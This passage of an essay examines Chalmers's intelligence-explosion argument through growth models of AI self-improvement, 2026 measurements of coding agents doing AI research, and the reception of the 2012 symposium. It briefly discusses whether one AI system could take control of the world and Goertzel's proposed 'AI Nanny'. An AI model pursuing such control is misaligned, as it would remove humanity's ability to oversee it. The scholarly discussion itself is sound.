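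Thorstad thinks that dropping the strong version weakens the case for catastrophe. Slower growth gives rivals and governments time to react, so it is harder to show that one AI system could take control of the world. Less powerful systems would be less able to destroy humanity, and a more distant danger is a weaker reason to act now. The weak version may justify serious concern about safety, but it does not support all of Bostrom's argument.

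#### When progress accelerates

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version with a growth model. It belongs to a family that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which new ideas become harder to find, so the model includes Thorstad's second reason from the start. In its usual form, as Ord sets it out:

Rate of change of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β, called *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

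Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If doubling efficiency doubles the research labour, progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition. The table gives examples in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

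| *r* | Extra research labour needed to keep the same growth rate after each doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 133% | 14.0 months | 21.8 years |
| 1 | 100% | 12.0 months | 10.0 years |
| 1.077 | 90% | 11.4 months | 8.1 years |
| 1.51 | 58% | 9.5 months | 4.3 years |
| 2.42 | 33% | 8.0 months | 2.9 years |

All these values except 1 come from the discussion of the draft. The draft used estimates that Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2024, and it gave *r* as 1.51 for linear programming, a standard optimization problem. A reader pointed out that the source's median estimate was 1.077. Kirk-Giannini replied that he distrusted the source's more complex model and had meant to use its simpler estimates throughout, so another figure, 1.58, should have been 1.66. He also accepted that one 90% confidence interval should start at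 0.82, not 0.082. The corrected interval, 0.82 to 2.42, still includes values at which progress would slow down.

The same reader disputed the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles the research labour, arguing that copies of one AI share the same blind spots and that a company staffed by them would suffer from groupthink. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less able ones. This disagreement could determine whether progress accelerates. If *r* is 1.51, progress accelerates as long as the percentage growth in labour is at least two-thirds of the percentage growth in efficiency. If *r* is 1.077, it has to be at least 93%.

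The model may also give too much weight to research labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cautions that progress probably also depends on experiments, some of which need a lot of computing power. A million extra AI researchers might then spend much of their time waiting for computers, a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. But the model also holds computing power fixed when it is likely to grow, which makes its forecasts too cautious.

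Ord adds that a model of this kind describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not in intelligence itself. In Chalmers's terms, it shows how one capacity, G, might amplify itself, but not whether other capacities that people care about would rise with it. But Chalmers's fallback against McDermott was that enough speed and enough copies would come close to AI++ by themselves. If he is right, an explosion in labour would matter nearly as much as one in intelligence.

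### How long each generation takes

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each gain, not how long it takes. Chalmers's amplification premise says that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades, so it also requires fairly short generations. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. That would be 98 years if each generation lasted two years, but about eight if each lasted two months.

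Growth models usually treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time and shows that it limits the most extreme forms of growth. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so intelligence cannot reach infinity by then, however large the steps are. Hyperbolic growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. For example, if the first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into four years.

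Ord doubts that generation times can fall so far. An AI agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but better training methods take months and new chipmaking technology takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, become exponential and very fast, and finally level off. This supports Thorstad's doubts about hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't rule out Chalmers's argument, which requires only a large finite gain.

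### AI agents in AI research

By 2026 AI companies were measuring how much of their own research AI could do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

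These results are most relevant to the equivalence premise, because they show machines doing more of the work that human researchers do. They are weaker evidence for the amplification premise, which is about what happens once machines are better than the best humans. Agents whose success rate doubles have not necessarily become twice as capable of designing AI. Success rates also cannot exceed 100%, so they would eventually level off even if the agents' abilities were growing explosively.

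The differences between tasks also bear on Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Even if two-to-four-hour tasks made up all of a researcher's work, and agents did 46% of it instantly, research would go less than twice as fast while people still had to do the rest.

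## What participants and critics said about the symposium

Chalmers hoped to make the argument for an intelligence explosion more rigorous and to interest academics in it. Several people who followed the discussion thought he had made the subject more respectable, though few credited him with new ideas. Most of these people had either contributed to the symposium or already wanted academics to take the subject seriously, so critics' remarks are especially useful.

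### Respectability and originality

Before the symposium came out, members of an internet forum where many people already worried about superintelligent AI discussed what it might achieve. One was pleased that supporters could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind. Another expected the special issue to help junior academics who were interested in the subject but did not feel free to publish on it. Such an effect is plausible and would not show up in citation counts, but this was only a prediction, and it concerned people who already took the subject seriously.

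Forum members also expected critics to bring up Chalmers's work on zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Dennett came close in his symposium commentary, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). He praised Chalmers's paper for its clarity and "impressive scholarship" but treated it as a mystery story, with Chalmers's view of consciousness as the mystery.

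Chalmers thinks any physical explanation of consciousness leaves a gap. He also thinks a person would stay conscious if each neuron in their brain were replaced by a chip that did the same job. Dennett wondered why the second view had not led him to abandon the first. Chalmers replied that the thought experiment shows only that chips and neurons are on a par, so any gap between neurons and consciousness would be just as large between chips and consciousness. He added that his views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the singularity paper.

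One of the best-known philosophers in the symposium wrote mostly about something other than Chalmers's argument. His only concrete objection to it was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about.

Three years later Dennett was more dismissive. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he compared the singularity to a story people repeat because it is faintly plausible and pleasantly frightening. He named Chalmers, with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, among the "illustrious converts" who made the idea hard to ignore. Chalmers was not quite a convert, since he had thought a singularity was possible since the early 1990s. But Dennett was mocking the idea, so he had no motive to exaggerate how much Chalmers's name had helped it.

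The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also wrote a commentary, gave a more detailed assessment in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He wrote that knowledgeable readers already knew Chalmers's core arguments from Vinge, Kurzweil and others, who had presented them more casually, but that Chalmers gave them a "full-on analytic-philosophy treatment, which yielded some value". As an example, he cited Chalmers's restatement of the argument without relying on a single scale of intelligence.

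Goertzel thought Bostrom had later done much the same for Yudkowsky, whose ideas about the dangers of superintelligence had appeared mainly in blog posts, essays and on mailing lists. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, independently described *Superintelligence* as imposing "the rigors of analytic philosophy" on ideas from the margins of academic thought. Both comparisons support the claim that a philosopher's restatement could give these ideas standing. They also count against the originality of such a restatement, although Chalmers never claimed to have invented the main themes.

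Goertzel credited the change in public attitudes mainly to recent practical successes in AI. People who heard that he was building human-level AI used to tell him it was impossible, but by 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it. He thought Bostrom's book might have helped to alarm Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, but did not suggest that Bostrom was following Chalmers's example.

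The strongest claims that Chalmers was first come from people writing about the symposium. Awret, its editor, called him the first to give the singularity a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis. Cave reviewed the 2016 book for *Literary Review* in *AI vs IQ* and called Chalmers the first important mainstream philosopher to take the idea at face value. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, so Cave's claim depends a good deal on who counts as "mainstream".

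Cave also said he had been sceptical because the "quasi-religious awe" around the singularity reminded him of old myths about immortality. He came to think that people can project such fantasies onto an event that will nonetheless happen, and that there was good reason to take the arguments seriously, "as Chalmers does". He does not say that the paper alone changed his mind, but few other readers have described a similar change in print.

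### Who wrote the commentaries

Awret planned to include futurists in the symposium, along with philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, cognitive scientists and biologists. The contents page lists Kurzweil and Tipler, a physicist who argues that the laws of nature make a singularity inevitable, so a reader could easily get the impression that futurists had taken over the symposium.

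In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 papers' 28 authors by field. He listed nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and eight people from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology. The other three were two writers and Shulman.

He also sorted the papers by opinion, cautioning that his numbers were approximate. Four firmly endorsed a singularity, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were firmly sceptical. These counts leave out the philosopher Richard Brown's paper, which is about consciousness. The following table combines the two lists and treats Shulman and Bostrom's joint paper as philosophy.

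| Field | Firmly for | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Firmly sceptical | Unclassed | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| AI research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 26 |

Fifteen of the 26 papers were favourable. Papers by AI researchers were more often favourable (six of eight) than the others (nine of 18), and no philosopher's paper endorsed a singularity outright. One forum member had wrongly predicted that most responses would be negative or dismissive. People who thought the subject silly had little reason to contribute, so the split doesn't reliably measure academic opinion. An early list of expected contributors included the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, but neither appears in the symposium.

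Whether futurists dominated depends on who counts as one. Chalmers did not use the label when he sorted the authors by field, and he listed Kurzweil as an AI researcher, although he had called him an inventor and futurist in the 2010 paper. Goertzel ran an AI company and also wrote about the distant future. Hanson is an academic economist who has written a book about a society of emulated brains, and Tipler is an academic physicist whose argument concerns the end of the universe. A count based on profession might include only Kurzweil, while one based on subject matter might include all four, out of 28 authors. Adding Bostrom, Shulman, Broderick, Hutter, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber brings the total to ten.

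Futurists were a majority only if the word covers everyone sympathetic to a singularity, and in that sense the charge adds little beyond the critic's disagreement with them. The four people most likely to count as futurists didn't take a common position either. Kurzweil wrote mainly about consciousness. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build anything more intelligent and delay a singularity until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that this would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time one existed, someone would probably have built a more intelligent system without its restrictions.

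Hanson was mildly sceptical because he thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. He argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce vast increases in intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but far short of AI++.

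The proportion of philosophers was also typical for the subject. *Intelligence Unbound*, the 2014 collection that includes Chalmers's pages on uploading, had 29 contributors. Its reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* noted that only ten gave academic affiliations in philosophy, two of them students.

A better criticism is that most of the philosophers wrote about something other than the intelligence explosion. Of their eight papers, only those by Bringsjord, Prinz, and Shulman and Bostrom were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would arrive. Two of the others were about consciousness, two were about personal identity, and Steinhart's was about connections with theology. Philosophers of mind would have been discussing consciousness and personal identity anyway, so the symposium seems to have drawn many of the philosophers to the topic through questions they already cared about.

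### Links to the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute's involvement is a more serious reason to doubt the project's independence. The institute invited Chalmers to its 2009 summit, and its staff read his paper before publication. Chalmers thanked its president, Michael Vassar, and one of its researchers, Shulman, for their comments. Shulman then co-wrote one of the commentaries.

An organisation that wanted more attention for the singularity had closer links to the 2010 paper than to the symposium. It helped bring the paper about and had a chance to comment on it before publication. Only one of the symposium's 28 authors was visibly connected to the organisation. The editor, Awret, was a physicist, though he thanked Goertzel for advice.

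The institute influenced the paper, but people connected with the institute still criticized it. Chalmers gave Shulman and Bostrom's commentary as one reason for reducing his evolutionary argument to a secondary role. McDermott, who had also commented on the paper before publication, became one of its firmest opponents in the symposium. Still, the paper's links to the institute make it weak evidence that academic philosophers came to the idea of an intelligence explosion unprompted.

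### The charge of speculation

In 2009 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York and attacked the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He thought Chalmers had read too much science fiction, and wrote that such performances give "philosophy a bad name". According to Pigliucci, Chalmers extrapolated from trends in computing power, would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and gave no positive reasons for his premises. He also objected that if a defeater is anything that might get in the way, Chalmers's conclusion amounts to saying that something is true unless it is false.

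Most of these objections do not apply to the paper that Chalmers published the following year. In it he defined his terms, including "defeater", argued for each premise and rejected forecasts based on hardware trends. Chalmers thanked audiences at City University, among other places, for discussion, so complaints like Pigliucci's may have improved the paper. Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers had not specified how the self-amplifying capacity G relates to the abilities people care about. This objection still partly applies, because the published argument does not settle how strong that relationship is.

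In the paper, Chalmers accepted that his discussion would be speculative and did not promise conclusive arguments or final answers, but he thought it could still have "at least a modicum of rigor". Explicit premises let opponents see exactly what they have to deny and consider what denying it would commit them to.

Chalmers thought that setting out his premises explicitly had only partly succeeded in getting sceptics to say which one they rejected. Of the seven firm sceptics in the symposium, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with the argument in detail. The other four mostly expressed doubts without saying which premise was false. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, and Heylighen stressed the importance of having a body in a rich environment. Chalmers replied that nothing in the argument equates intelligence with information processing. Readers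 can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout, he argued, and engineers can give an AI a robotic body and other intelligent systems to interact with. These replies show the value of explicit premises, but they leave the engineering problems unsolved.

Stating an argument's premises explicitly does not make it less speculative. Chalmers and Prinz, both academic philosophers, disagreed about how superintelligent beings would behave, though neither had any evidence on the question. Prinz suggested that if a singularity is likely, we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching most of them, much as scientists leave a program running overnight, and so would have little to fear from us.

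Tipler's commentary is the hardest case for anyone defending the symposium against this charge. As Chalmers summarises it, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate, which would violate unitarity, a principle of quantum mechanics that roughly means information is never lost.
2. The universe must therefore end in collapse.
3. A collapse would break the second law of thermodynamics unless the universe had no event horizons (boundaries from beyond which no signal can return).
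4. Avoiding event horizons requires a spatially closed universe and an infinite series of contractions called "Kasner crushings".
5. No unintelligent process could produce that series, and no carbon-based life could survive so close to the collapse.
6. So there must be artificial intelligence, and physics requires a singularity.

Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but he expected most physicists to question several of the claims, including those about black holes and the final collapse. He also found two gaps unrelated to the physics. An intelligence could be made of something other than carbon without being artificial, and an AI no more intelligent than a human might be enough. The argument also gives no reason to expect the AI before the universe nears its end, so it doesn't support Chalmers's claim about the next few centuries.

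Setting out the steps made the gaps easy to find, which was Chalmers's stated reason for making premises explicit. But numbering an argument's steps does little to guarantee that it is sound. Readers who already thought the singularity was fanciful could reasonably have asked why an academic journal had printed this argument.

In a speculative commentary, Schmidhuber said people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly because AI research had nearly reached it, and pointed to Gödel machines, his design for self-improving programs. Chalmers recommended caution about AI researchers who make bold claims for their own frameworks, and noted that working versions lagged far behind the theory.

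### Whether the subject deserved attention

Dennett and McDermott both thought there were more important things to discuss than the singularity. Dennett was concerned about people's dependence on the internet, and McDermott about an environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war.

Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that thinking about the singularity might not improve the outcome, but argued that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

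This is a convincing answer to anyone who wants no research on the subject, because a hundred people's time is a small commitment compared with what a singularity might do. It is less convincing as a case for philosophers in particular, since the hundred might all be computer scientists. The reply also works for any possible catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening, so Chalmers still needs his main argument to show that a singularity is that likely.

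### Reviews of the 2016 book

Philosophers seem to have published very little about the symposium as a whole. Most philosophical criticism addresses the singularity itself or Chalmers's argument. Pigliucci's post, the most hostile response to name Chalmers, came out before both the paper and the commentaries. The notices of the 2016 book that are easiest to find come from general publications.

The reviews of the book quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks were mostly kind. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in *New Scientist*, called it "certainly the best book about the singularity". He also described its 26 scholars as "valiantly grappling with ghosts", so he was evidently praising the effort more than the subject. Andrew Hedgecock of the *Morning Star* found the book timely and provocative. Booksellers choose flattering extracts, and neither reviewer mentions the book's effect on philosophy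 in the passages quoted.

The computer programmer John Walker was much harsher in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017), on his personal website. One contributor struck him as a confidence man and another as a crackpot, though he thought their chapters were among the more interesting. He directed most of his scorn at the nine chapters he attributed to academic philosophers, which he called mostly "word games masquerading as profound thought".

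Walker took the singularity seriously and thought extrapolating from computing trends was a conservative way to forecast. So he objected that the book contained too much philosophy, the opposite of the complaint about futurists. He argued that philosophers are badly suited to the subject because experiments can settle its questions, including whether an uploaded mind would be conscious. Experiments may settle whether a singularity will occur. But if an upload without consciousness would behave exactly like a conscious one, as philosophers' zombies behave exactly like conscious people, it is hard to see what experiment could tell them apart.
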